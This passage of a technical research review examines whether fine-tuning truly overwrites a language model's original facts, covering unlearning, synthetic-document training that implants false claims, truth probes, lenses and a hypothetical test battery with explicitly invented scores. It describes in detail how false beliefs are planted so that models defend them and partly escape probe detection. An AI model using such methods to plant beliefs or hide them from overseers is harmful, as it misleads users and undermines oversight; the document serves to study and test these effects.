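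Kodama and colleagues removed a clause in three ways. Gradient ascent trains the network to do badly on it. The task-vector method trains a copy to do better on the clause and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause. They then trained each network only on other clauses, for up to 60 passes through the data:

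| Method | Change in the clause's pattern (cosine distance) | Runs in which the clause returned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 83% |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 0% |

A cosine distance of 0 means the pattern points in the same direction as before, and 1 means it is at right angles to its old direction. The first two methods hardly changed the pattern's direction, but they may have made it weaker, which cosine distance does not measure. Training on other clauses then often made the network recognise the missing one again. These networks only detect whether a clause is present, so no new answer was competing with the old one.

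### What changes when there is a new answer

Unlearning is meant to remove the original answer, while a correction also has to establish a new one. This difference could make the original answer either more or less likely to survive a correction. Gradient difference trains directly against the original answer, yet retraining can still recover it. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the probability of Portland only to the extent that the model still predicts it, so more of the original answer might remain. But the same key also has to retrieve the new answer, and in the one-matrix memory an exact replacement cancels the old answer completely.

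A relearning test for corrections would retrain the model on its original wrong answers to some of the corrected questions, then check whether its other original errors return. If the model kept giving a corrected answer, such as "Seattle", its original answer, "Portland", might still be stored, because the correction could still be overriding it. If the model answered "Portland", the retraining might only have taught it to give plausible wrong answers.

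A second model could help with the latter problem. Before the correction, a researcher would train it on a different set of equally plausible errors, such as placing the Space Needle in Tacoma. Both models would then receive the same correction and the same retraining on a separate set of errors that both had made. If the first model tended to answer Portland again and the second Tacoma, each must have kept a trace of its original answer.

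## Does training on many consistent documents change what the model believes?

Most of the edits and corrections described so far taught a model a fact in one sentence or a few wordings. A developer could instead generate thousands of articles, reports and textbook passages in which the Space Needle stands in Seattle, and train the model on them. This method, synthetic document fine-tuning, can change a model's answers to distantly related questions as well as direct ones, so it might leave less of the original answer behind. But researchers have mostly used it to replace truths with falsehoods, and several of the signs of changed belief they look for also appear in models that must still store the original fact.

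### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum and colleagues begin with several paragraphs describing a world in which the chosen claim is true. One such claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The description supplies background, reasons and consequences, because the claim alone leaves too many details unspecified. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for instance, the documents would have to be consistent about whether the length of a year had changed.

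A language model uses this description to list suitable kinds of document, propose specific ideas for each kind, write the documents, and then criticise and revise them. The documents average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 documents contain roughly 20 million tokens. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim with the model the researchers mostly used.

They then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to predict the text, as in pretraining, using a rank-64 LoRA adapter. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and started each synthetic document with a fixed marker, which was excluded from the loss. Without these precautions, the model mentioned the claim in irrelevant contexts. When asked how American regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, one model brought up false trial results for a particular drug.

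Slocum and colleagues trained a separate model on each of 24 claims, which they had sorted by plausibility:

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and seals its own cracks |
| Events before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022 (they rejected it) |
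| Events after the cutoff | 5 | Assad's forces crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

The last class is unusual because the model had no earlier answer to replace. That class also includes the June 2025 attack on Minnesota lawmakers, which really happened.

For comparison, they tried to implant the same claims with a system prompt, using the most convincing of 20 prompts, and with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit replaces the object of one statement at a time, so they had to split each description into single-sentence edits, which often lost the context connecting the sentences.

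Researchers have measured "belief depth", the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. A deep belief affects how the model performs related tasks, persists when challenged, and produces hidden states similar to those for true statements.

### Indirect questions, debate and longer reasoning

The indirect questions never stated the claim. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Models trained on documents usually answered in line with the false version, except on some egregious claims. Models with the system prompt usually did too, but models edited with AlphaEdit rarely did. The document-trained models also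 gave the false version in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

When challenged, document-trained models held to false claims more than prompted ones did. Slocum and colleagues told each model that its recent training had included something false, and asked it to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". The document-trained model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model gave the real result. Document-trained models also held to most claims over four turns of debate with a second language model. In the published Kansas debate, however, the opponent mainly attacked the story's consistency and did not present the actual vote count.

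The document-trained models gave the false version much less often when they received stronger evidence, in the form of a simulated web search that returned a full account of the true version. But for most kinds of claim, a search result supporting the false version swayed the original model about as much. The document-trained models may therefore have taken the true version from the search result rather than from their weights. The reversion tests on edited models needed the same kind of control.

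Longer reasoning had little effect. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on six of the claims and instructed it to look for contradictions while reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched from one answer to the other in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. In one trace, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice for baking cakes, then settled on 450°F. Unless the training documents had mentioned 350°F as a mistake, the original answer was still available to the model when it gave the new one.

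The gravity claim is the clearest case of the original fact surviving training. The model applied the false claim in physics problems but rejected it when criticising a text. Egregiously false claims in general held up poorly under this kind of scrutiny. When the model was given the full true and false descriptions side by side, it seldom chose the false one.

### What truth probes found

Slocum and colleagues trained the first probes on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions about which category a person, company or plant belonged to. They then applied the probes to answers about the implanted claims. For most claims outside the egregious class, the probes classified the implanted version as true and the original version as false.

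The system prompt produced the same inversion without changing any weights, so the prompted model must have stored the original fact exactly as before. A probe that classifies "The Space Needle is in Portland" as false after a correction therefore doesn't show that training overwrote the Portland association. The result may also depend partly on the format. Each test statement was a multiple-choice question followed by an answer letter, and the probe may have been detecting whether that letter matched the model's own choice. With answers in full sentences, the inversion was weaker, and the probes also misclassified many statements in the untrained model.

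The second set of probes was a much stricter test. The researchers trained one Llama 3.1 8B model on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 topics the training had not covered. They then used 59 of the 60 topics to find a single direction in the hidden states that separated true from false, and tested it on the remaining topic. The true claims came from the same document pipeline as the false ones, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting synthetic text.

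These probes distinguished most implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, but they missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. An implanted claim that contradicts little else in the model can therefore have hidden states that linear probes of this kind cannot distinguish from those of a true claim, at least at the one layer tested.

Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claims. They broke one probe's direction down into features that respond to recognisable kinds of text. Some responded to false statements or hypothetical scenarios, as expected if the model treated the claims as untrue. Others responded to what is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than web text did, so the probe may have relied partly on their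 writing style.

It is just as risky to infer that the old claim is gone because a probe finds no difference between the new claim and what the model already knew. That result shows that the new claim resembles knowledge, but the model could still store the old one. Slocum and colleagues did not run a relearning test to check whether it did.

### The same signs without training on the claim

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, give a stronger reason to distinguish how deeply a model believes a fact from whether training has overwritten what it believed before. They wanted a single model that would treat any fact placed inside a special tag as its own knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by its fact inside the tag. After training, they put false facts in the tag that the model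 had never seen.

A response counted as a success if it acted on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The original model sometimes acted on a tagged fact, but its responses nearly always mentioned the tag or the prompt, so part of the rise came from leaving out those mentions.

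The trained model invented supporting evidence for tagged falsehoods and dismissed the true versions as outdated. Sutradhar and Roger also looked for internal signs of disbelief with a Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that estimates how a change at an intermediate layer would affect the final layer. When the original model processed a tagged falsehood, the lens showed words such as "false" and "incorrect" in the middle layers. After training, these words were about as rare as they were for true facts.

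The model was not trained on these particular falsehoods, so such training could not have removed the original facts from its weights. At the learning rate the researchers chose, the model asserted false facts no more often than the untrained model when the tag was absent. A model can therefore apply a false claim, defend it and show little internal sign of rejecting it, while the original answer remains available without the tag.

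The models differed more under pushback. When a user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted its answer, it gave up the tagged fact more often than models trained on documents about that one fact did. Further training that rewarded the model for not citing the tag narrowed the gap. But that reward closely matched the measure of success, and the model may only have learned not to mention the tag.

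### Which claims are easiest to implant?

Slocum and colleagues also tried to predict which claims the model would adopt. The original model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted this only weakly. The probability the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question was a much better predictor, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most of their measures.

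Like the correlations for single-fact edits, this figure partly reflects how the model treated the claims before fine-tuning, when it already favoured the false version of many events after the cutoff.

The number of documents each claim needed is better evidence of resistance, and it supports the same conclusion. Models usually began giving the false version in their answers after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Acceptance of egregious claims kept rising with more documents. Repeating 2,000 documents many times worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones for plausible claims, but not for egregious ones. For a made-up convention in software comments, acceptance on open questions fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers used the 2,000 repeated documents instead of the 40,000 different ones for the same number of training steps.

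A rank-one adapter did much worse than a rank-64 adapter after one pass through the documents, but it reached strong results after ten passes. This fits the earlier finding that low rank can slow learning without preventing the model's answers from changing.

### Variety

To test whether variety matters, Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of one description. Variety made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved results on indirect ones, so a developer who asked only direct questions, such as "Where is the Space Needle?", would have missed the benefit.

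In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with far less text. They taught Qwen3 models invented facts, either by repeating a statement in two formats or by training on 24 varied examples. After repetition, the models could often state a fact but not use it. They gave relevant but inadequate answers to 26% to 28% of questions, compared with 3% to 4% after varied training. Varied examples that only restated the fact, without showing how to apply it, produced most of the improvement.

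The researchers then taught twenty facts in sequence. At the end, the model correctly answered 46% of questions about the first nineteen if every fact had come with varied examples, and 1% if every fact had come as a repeated statement. A separate experiment with one original fact and ten later ones showed where the difference came from:

| How the model learned the ten later facts | Original fact learned by repetition | Original fact learned from varied examples |
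|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Varied examples | 47.8% | 44.2% |

How the model learned the original fact hardly mattered, so a well-made correction about the Space Needle could still disappear after badly made training on other subjects. Repetition also changed the weights more than variety did. O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this, so smaller updates may explain part of the advantage of variety.

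In 54 cases, training on repeated statements left the model unable to answer any question about an earlier fact, but the statement of that fact kept a median of 69% of its original gain in log-probability. More than two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from facts taught later.

### Background stories and multi-step questions

Documents may also help by connecting a fact to others. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) paired each new fact with a short story, such as an article about a company's new chief executive. A copy of the model that could see the story answered questions, and a second copy learned to give the same answers, mostly without seeing the story. To answer many of the questions, the model had to combine the new fact with another, for example to name the slogan of the company that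 the new executive leads.

The table shows Qwen3-32B's accuracy on questions that required reasoning from realistic updates involving fictional people. The model answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Training | Multi-step questions in unfamiliar forms | Questions needing two or three new facts |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 4.2% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 80.2% | 36.5% |
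| Learning from the copy with stories, direct questions | 85.3% | 62.5% |
| Learning from the copy with stories, multi-step questions | 94.1% | 71.9% |

The last two rows used the same teaching arrangement, so comparing them isolates the effect of the questions. The second and third rows differ in both the stories and the training targets, so they don't show how much the stories contributed. A correction should therefore include questions such as which airport serves the Space Needle, because the model may not work out the answer on its own.

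### Consistency

Varied documents can easily contradict one another. Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents and revised them in different ways. Making the documents agree with the description and state the claim more directly both helped substantially. Making them look realistic and replacing invented experts with famous ones mattered much less.

In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined sets of false passages meant to make a model forget facts about public figures. One passage might place Stephen King's birth in Beijing and another in London. They compared the passages' training gradients in pairs. The gradients pointed in conflicting directions in nearly half the pairs, compared with fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages.

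Suppose a one-matrix memory that initially answers Portland is trained on some documents that say Seattle and others that say Tacoma. While the model still gives Portland nearly all the probability, the updates point along u(Seattle) − u(Portland) and u(Tacoma) − u(Portland). Both make Portland less likely, and the cosine between them is 0.5. Once the probability is split equally between Seattle and Tacoma, the updates point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. Training then keeps moving the weights without settling on either city. Each new answer also leads Portland by less than a single consistent answer would, so a change of wording could bring Portland back more easily.

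When Ye and colleagues made all the passages consistent, accuracy on the facts to be forgotten fell from 0.488 to 0.376, while accuracy on other facts barely changed. When only 90% of the passages were consistent, accuracy on the facts to be forgotten did not fall (0.509). Such a sudden change between 90% and 100% is surprising, and the consistent and inconsistent passages were also generated differently, so consistency may not be the only cause. The test measured only whether the model stopped giving its original answers.

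### Documents that say the claim is false

A developer correcting a model's error may want the training documents to mention it, for example by explaining that the Space Needle is not in Portland. This could backfire if the model learns the error and ignores the denial. Slocum and colleagues tested a related case by putting a warning at the top of every synthetic document. The short version said that the document was synthetic and meant to teach something false, and the longer one also identified the false parts. The warnings made training less effective at instilling egregious claims but made little or no difference for more plausible ones, although the model could recognise the documents as false when asked.

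The training objective helps explain this. The model is trained to predict each word of the document, and the warning is only part of the context for those predictions. Training on each sentence that gives the oven temperature as 450°F still raises the probability the model assigns to 450°F, and this change can carry over to prompts without a warning.

One setup did prevent the model from adopting the claims. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with a system prompt that described the false version and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the prompt, the model answered truthfully. They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not its usual answers. A simpler possibility is that the instruction already made the false answers likely, leaving little for training to change.

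These documents opened with a warning and then asserted the claim throughout, whereas a correction would deny the claim in the same sentence that states it. In other work, O'Neill and colleagues included examples that contrast a new fact with common knowledge, while Sutradhar and Roger removed every allusion to the true version from their documents. Neither team compared the two approaches. A direct test would be to train one model on articles that only say the Space Needle is in Seattle and another on articles that also say it is not in Portland, then measure how often each model reverts to answering Portland.

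### Traces on unrelated text

Training on many documents about one subject also changes a model's hidden states on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after such training, including 20 models trained on synthetic documents. The method runs both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averages the difference between their middle-layer hidden states at each of the first five tokens. For a small Gemma model trained on the cake documents, the word that best matched this difference was "Culinary". Adding the difference to the model's hidden states made it write about cake baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

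This resembles the common shift that hid older facts in the experiments by Palit and colleagues, since one change affects many unrelated prompts. Removing this change from the document-trained models made them worse at predicting their training documents but better on unrelated text. Part of what a model learns from the documents is therefore a general bias towards their subject.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though it sometimes made the model learn the claim less well. Because the trace records only the difference between the two models, it shows what the training was about but not whether the original answer survived.

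### Correcting an error instead of implanting one

All these experiments taught falsehoods or invented facts, and most contradicted something true that the model already knew. An inverse cube law, for example, conflicts with everything the model has learned about orbits and tides, and each of those facts can help it recover the truth. When training corrects an error, the new answer fits the rest of the model's knowledge. If the imaginary model already knows that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair and that Seattle hosted the fair, the correction removes a conflict with those facts.

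Among the 24 claims, the closest cases are probably the five about events before the cutoff. Like a stray error about a building, they contradict some of the training text but little general knowledge. Document training made these claims fairly robust, and the stricter probes missed three of them. A true correction might do at least as well. But a widely repeated misconception could have far more support than a stray error, and the documents would then have to overcome many connected mistakes.

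Training on false documents may also do some damage that training on true ones would not. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling real people and places from invented ones. When Ye and colleagues tested the basic false-passage method on Llama 3, the share of responses without hallucinations on an unrelated benchmark fell from 71% to 38%. They attribute the drop to the model practicing making things up, which it would not do with true documents.

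Slocum and colleagues implanted true claims as controls for the probes, not to correct answers the model had consistently got wrong. Their method would be well suited to correcting the dark-matter error that Becker and colleagues found, because every document could distinguish dark matter's share of matter (85%) from its share of total mass and energy (27%).

Researchers could train a second copy of the model on equally varied documents that give a false share, such as 60%. If the first copy learned the true figure from fewer documents and kept it through more challenges, the likely reason would be that the true figure fits better with the model's other knowledge. Neither result would show that the old answer was gone, so a relearning test would still be needed.

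## Which tests can tell a corrected fact from the old one restated?

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model that places the Space Needle in Portland so that it answers Seattle instead. The easiest checks before release are to read a few answers for style, look at the training loss and ask "Where is the Space Needle?" All three results can look good even if the model still stores Portland as the location.

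Fluent answers are weak evidence that a fact was corrected, because fine-tuning teaches style along with facts. Several of the Sardinian models wrote polished biographies full of errors. A low training loss can also mislead, because during training the model predicts each word of a passage given all the words before it, a procedure called teacher forcing. If "Seattle" has already appeared in the passage, the model can predict the second "Seattle" by copying. According to *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026), the loss can therefore understate how hard the new knowledge is to learn.

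Teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer's opening tokens and checks only what comes next, also inflates test scores. The models that Gu and colleagues edited with UltraEdit scored 90% with this help but 59% when they had to write the whole answer. Even the unedited model scored 46% with the help and 18% without it. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) recommends against teacher forcing in tests for this reason.

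A single question tests the model's response to only one format. In *InstructReplay* (2026), models fine-tuned on specialist facts had their scores collapse on benchmarks that require a written answer, but barely change on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam scored from the probabilities of the options.

The tests below are listed roughly from fastest to slowest. When Gu and colleagues timed their tests, multiple choice took less than a minute and log-probability scoring took less than two. Grading the written answers one at a time with another language model would have taken almost eleven hours.

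### Before training

The tester should first record what the base model answers and how consistently. One way is to collect ten answers per claim, as Becker and colleagues did. Another is Kaplan and colleagues' method, SLiCK, which varies the worked examples in the prompt and sorts facts into four levels, from those the model always gets right to those it never gets right. To plan a correction, a tester would count how often the same wrong answer appears.

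Researchers should also run every later test on the base model, because it may already pass without any editing. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) points out that unedited models often score the new answers in the zsRE question set highly. In Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the unedited model chose the new answer 33.7% of the time. After UltraEdit, the figure was 37.3%, a gain of only 3.6 percentage points, but without the unedited model's score it could look like a modest success.

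The developer needs to prepare two more controls before training. The developer can add facts about invented buildings to the training set, such as a "Quillon Tower" in Seattle. The model never had an answer for that tower, so if it says Portland, it is guessing. The developer can also train a second copy of the model on the same kind of text about buildings it already placed correctly. If that copy starts to write shorter answers or say yes more often, the training format caused the change, not the correction.

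### Scoring answers by log-probability

For a prompt x, the usual score is the margin between the corrected and the original answer:

margin = log P(o* | x) − log P(o | x)

A large margin shows that Seattle is ahead, but the margin also grows when Seattle rises and Portland stays put. A second score compares Portland with other answers typical of the relation, such as Tacoma, Spokane and Boise:

lead = log P(o | x) − average of log P(c | x) over the comparable answers c

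Training can raise the probability of all the answers to a type of question together. Before Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, it got 54 of their 422 older facts wrong. For 47 of those, it already ranked the right answer first among the possible answers, and only a continuation that was not an answer ranked higher. After training on unrelated facts, the model got 26 to 32 of these right, without any change in which answer it preferred. A rise in Seattle's probability could likewise mean only that the model has learned to reply with a city.

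If Portland's lead is no larger for the Space Needle than for the Quillon Tower, this prompt shows no trace of the original answer. A larger lead is a trace, but it may be too weak to matter. O'Neill and colleagues caution that their log-probability traces don't show that anyone could recover the forgotten facts. Outputs can also carry information unrelated to the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that process images whether a picture contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. Simple classifiers could then predict the sphere's size and material from the output logits, although the question mentioned neither.

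### Sorting the claims in free text

Next, the tester asks the model for a paragraph about the Space Needle, splits it into separate claims and compares each one with the recorded answers. If a claim repeats the original answer, the model did not learn the correction. A wrong claim that the base model never made is a new error. The tester checks claims that give the corrected answer in the later tests.

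A test that accepts a restatement of the corrected fact as a right answer will pass models that can recite the correction but not apply it. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model that an invented metal, Zorvathine, melts when cooled below −10 °C, then asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, the model had to conclude that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepted a restatement of the fact.

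Short answers can hide errors by leaving out details the model would get wrong. This may have happened in the Sardinian experiment, and the models in *InstructReplay* wrote shorter responses after fine-tuning. Asking about each detail directly guards against this, and the copy trained on facts the model already had right shows how much fine-tuning shortens answers even when it corrects nothing.

### Rewording and reversing the question

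If the model answers "Portland" to a reworded question that doesn't mention Portland, it has probably kept the original association. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports that after an ordinary LoRA adapter update, Qwen3-4B still gave its outdated answer to reworded questions 9.8% of the time on CounterFact, 6.8% on zsRE and 3.6% on MQuAKE, a set built around multi-step questions. The model could also say "Portland" by a lucky guess, so the tester should ask it the same reworded questions about the Quillon Tower.

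A model can also answer a series of questions correctly without having learned the fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on questions with the opposite meaning and found that they often still gave the new answer. A model that names Seattle when asked which city the Space Needle is *not* in has learned only to link the two names.

A reversed question gives the city and asks for the tower. "Which tower is Seattle's best-known landmark?" is a poor test of the correction, because training on "A is B" often fails to teach "B is A". "Which tower is Portland's best-known landmark?" is more useful, because if the base model answered "the Space Needle" and the corrected model still does, the original association from Portland to the Space Needle survives.

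### Recall and recognition

A model can stop giving an answer but still confirm it when asked. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) used full fine-tuning to teach eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters invented facts, each worded ten ways. They then replaced the answer in every training sentence and continued training. When asked an open question, the models then gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked whether the old answer was correct, they still replied yes, as they did for the new answer.

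This is unsurprising given the training objective. Training on sentences that put the Space Needle in Seattle makes "Portland" less likely as the next word in such sentences. None of them contains the question "Is the Space Needle in Portland?", so training doesn't directly make "yes" less likely. The result is closely relevant to corrections because it came from ordinary fine-tuning on a replacement answer, although the model had learned the old answers in earlier fine-tuning, not in pretraining.

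Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models, using the weekly American song chart. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models had more trouble rejecting a song that had held the same rank a week earlier or later than they did rejecting a random song from the top ten. For Gemini 3 Flash, songs from later weeks were about as hard to reject as songs from earlier ones, which looks more like confusion about dates than a surviving outdated fact.

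The models also learned to recognize a fact before they could recall it, and recognition held up better when they trained on something else. The training loss did not show this gap between recognition and recall. A model's acceptance of Seattle is therefore weak evidence that a correction has worked, but checking whether it still accepts Portland is a sensitive way to detect that the original answer has survived.

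The tester should ask about each city separately and count how often the model accepts only Seattle, only Portland, both or neither. Davidson and colleagues give such a breakdown for GPT 5.4 and basketball scores from 2013: 70% only the right score, 2.4% only the wrong one, 10% both and 17.6% neither. Multiplying the two separate acceptance rates gives the same figures, but this assumes that the two judgements are independent. A model inclined to say yes would accept both more often than that, so the tester should count the pairs directly. Asking about a third city, Tacoma, measures this inclination.

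A multiple-choice test forces a model that accepts both the old and new answers to pick one, so it shows which answer is stronger but not whether the model still accepts the weaker one. The order of the options made little difference in Gu and colleagues' check. Their unedited model chose the new answer 41% of the time when it was listed first and 38% when it was listed second.

### Knowing a fact and using it

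Multi-step questions seem to be a demanding test of a correction, but failing one doesn't necessarily mean the old answer is still interfering. A model corrected from Portland to Seattle might say the Space Needle is in Seattle but be unable to name the nearest airport. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found the same failure where there was no original answer to interfere.

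In one study, researchers trained six models on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before training, the models could answer at most 6% of a sample of questions about such facts. The researchers also asked two-step questions, which require combining two facts. For example, after learning that embryos express the protein IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, a model had to name a drug that targets a protein expressed in embryos. After training on 1,000 facts, the models recalled 97% to almost 100% of them but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the two-step questions.

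To find out whether the missing knowledge was somewhere in the network, Dai and colleagues used a form of activation patching that needs only one model and one question. They copied the hidden state at the subject's tokens from one layer and inserted it at the same tokens in another layer, then let the model finish. They repeated this for every pair of layers. The table shows the share of biomedical two-step questions that three of the models answered correctly:

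| Model | No help | Asked to reason in steps | State from another question | Own state, moved to another layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 13% | 15% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11% | 29% | 18% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 39% | 19% | 50% |

States from early or late layers helped most when moved into the middle layers. Dai and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores a fact in layers where the model's multi-step reasoning can't use it. Once the model can recite the fact, the loss is close to zero, so further training hardly changes the model.

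The last column is an upper bound, because a question counted as solved if any pair of layers worked, and Qwen2.5-3B's 36 layers give 1,296 pairs. The comparison with another question's state kept that state in its own layer, which allowed only 36 attempts. Part of the difference may therefore come from the number of attempts. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to make its state in one middle layer resemble its state in one later layer. Without patching, its accuracy on two-step questions rose from 10% to 19%.

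They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training on the facts behind one question at a time. Qwen2.5-3B then answered 32% of the two-step questions with LoRA and 61% with full fine-tuning, but for LLaMA-3.2-3B the figures were 30% and 32%. Both methods used the same learning rate, which probably put LoRA at a disadvantage.

A wrong airport is therefore evidence that the model still places the Space Needle in Portland only if it is Portland's airport. Even then, the answer may come from a separate error that nobody corrected. Questions about the Quillon Tower show how often the model fails when it has no original answer. The tester should also ask which airport serves Seattle, and repeat the two-step question with the tower's location stated in the prompt. In O'Neill and colleagues' model, accuracy at using facts supplied in the prompt fell from 83% to 74% after twenty rounds of training.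 A model like that could fail the airport question regardless of where it placed the Space Needle.

### Mentioning the original answer

The tester can also put "Portland" in the prompt before the question, a method Xie and colleagues used to bring back many edited facts. If the model still gives the corrected answer, the correction is robust to that prompt. If it answers "Portland", it may only be copying the prompt, so the tester needs to repeat the test with "Tacoma".

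In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer 79% of the time, and 6% of the time when given a passage supporting the original answer. The same kind of passage lowered the unedited model's rate from 34% to 14%. The researchers also tried passages supporting a third answer, but this control could not detect copying from the passage because the third answer was not among the options.

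### Inspecting the hidden states

With access to the model's internals, a tester can look for Portland in the middle layers. The logit lens is the quickest tool, but it assumes that hidden states there are already in the format that the output matrix takes as input. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens failed to produce plausible predictions for several model families. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's real ones by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with a difference of 0.0068 bits between the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

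Their tuned lens corrects the format by applying a trained matrix A and vector b at each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b until the lens's predictions match the model's final output as closely as possible. This training greatly reduced the bias and took less than an hour on eight graphics cards. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it, so a tester can use the same lens before and after a correction. But this lens approximates the base model's later layers, so it might itself help turn "Space Needle" into "Portland". Training a second lens on the corrected model would guard against that.

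Neither lens shows what the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the logit lens as correlational, not causal. Lincroft and colleagues explain that later layers may override a token that leads at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list. The test is therefore inconclusive if Portland doesn't appear. If Portland does appear, the tester should patch the hidden state and see whether the answer changes. Truth probes need the same caution, since a system prompt alone inverted them.

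### Retraining on some of the original errors

The relearning test comes last because it requires another training run. If retraining on half of the original errors brings back the other half, that other half must have remained in the weights, provided that a model with different original errors doesn't give the same answers after the same retraining. If the other half doesn't come back, the test is inconclusive.

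The table shows what each test should find under the four possible outcomes:

| Test | Overwritten | Redirected | Not learned | Newly invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Seattle | Seattle | Portland | Vancouver |
| Portland's lead over comparable cities | Same as for an invented tower | Usually larger | Very large | Uncertain |
| Reworded questions | Seattle | Mostly Seattle, sometimes Portland | Portland | Vancouver or other cities |
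| Nearest airport | Seattle's, or an unrelated error | Sometimes Portland's | Portland's | Usually an unrelated error |
| "Is it in Portland?" | No | Often yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Portland mentioned first | No more effect than Tacoma | More effect than Tacoma | Portland | Uncertain |
| Tuned lens | Portland never stands out | Portland may lead in middle layers | Portland leads to the end | Uncertain |
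| Retraining on other errors | Portland does not return | Portland often returns | Already Portland | Portland may return |

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the developer has corrected 200 misplaced buildings, including the Space Needle, and added the Quillon Tower to the training set as a control. All the scores below are made up:

| Test | Space Needle | Quillon Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, 20 answers | Seattle 20 | Seattle 20 |
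| Portland's lead over comparable cities | 3.0 (20 times as likely) | 0.4 (1.5 times as likely) |
| Ten rewordings, 10 answers each | Seattle 93, Portland 6, other 1 | Seattle 94, Portland 0, other 6 |
| Nearest airport, 20 answers | Seattle's 9, Portland's 8, other 3 | Seattle's 11, Portland's 1, other 8 |
| "Is it in Portland?", 20 answers | Yes 14 | Yes 3 |
| "Is it in Tacoma?", 20 answers | Yes 3 | Yes 3 |
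| Portland mentioned first, 20 answers | Portland 11 | Portland 4 |
| Tacoma mentioned first, 20 answers | Tacoma 4 | Tacoma 4 |
| Tuned lens, 32 layers | Portland ahead of Seattle in layers 15 to 22 | Portland never ahead |

The model answers the direct question perfectly, and a developer who ran only that test would release it. In the next row, Portland's probability is only about 1%, but this looks suspicious because it is still 20 times the figure for a comparable city. Portland's similarity to Seattle can't explain much of this, because Portland's lead is small for the Quillon Tower.

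Most of the wrong answers to the airport question come from the gap between knowing a fact and using it. The model gets 11 of 20 wrong, which looks like its worst result, but it also gets 9 wrong for the Quillon Tower. Only the difference in how often it names Portland's airport, 8 times compared with 1 for the Quillon Tower, points to the original error, and the model might have stored that airport as a separate fact.

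The yes/no results are harder to dismiss. The model accepts Portland 14 times and Tacoma only 3 times, so it isn't simply inclined to say yes. Mentioning Portland also changes its answer far more often than mentioning Tacoma does, so copying the mentioned city can't be the whole explanation. The six "Portland" answers to reworded questions came without any mention of the city. All six were answers to two of the ten rewordings, both of which asked how to visit the tower. The correction is less reliable on those two, though the model still answered "Seattle" most of the time.

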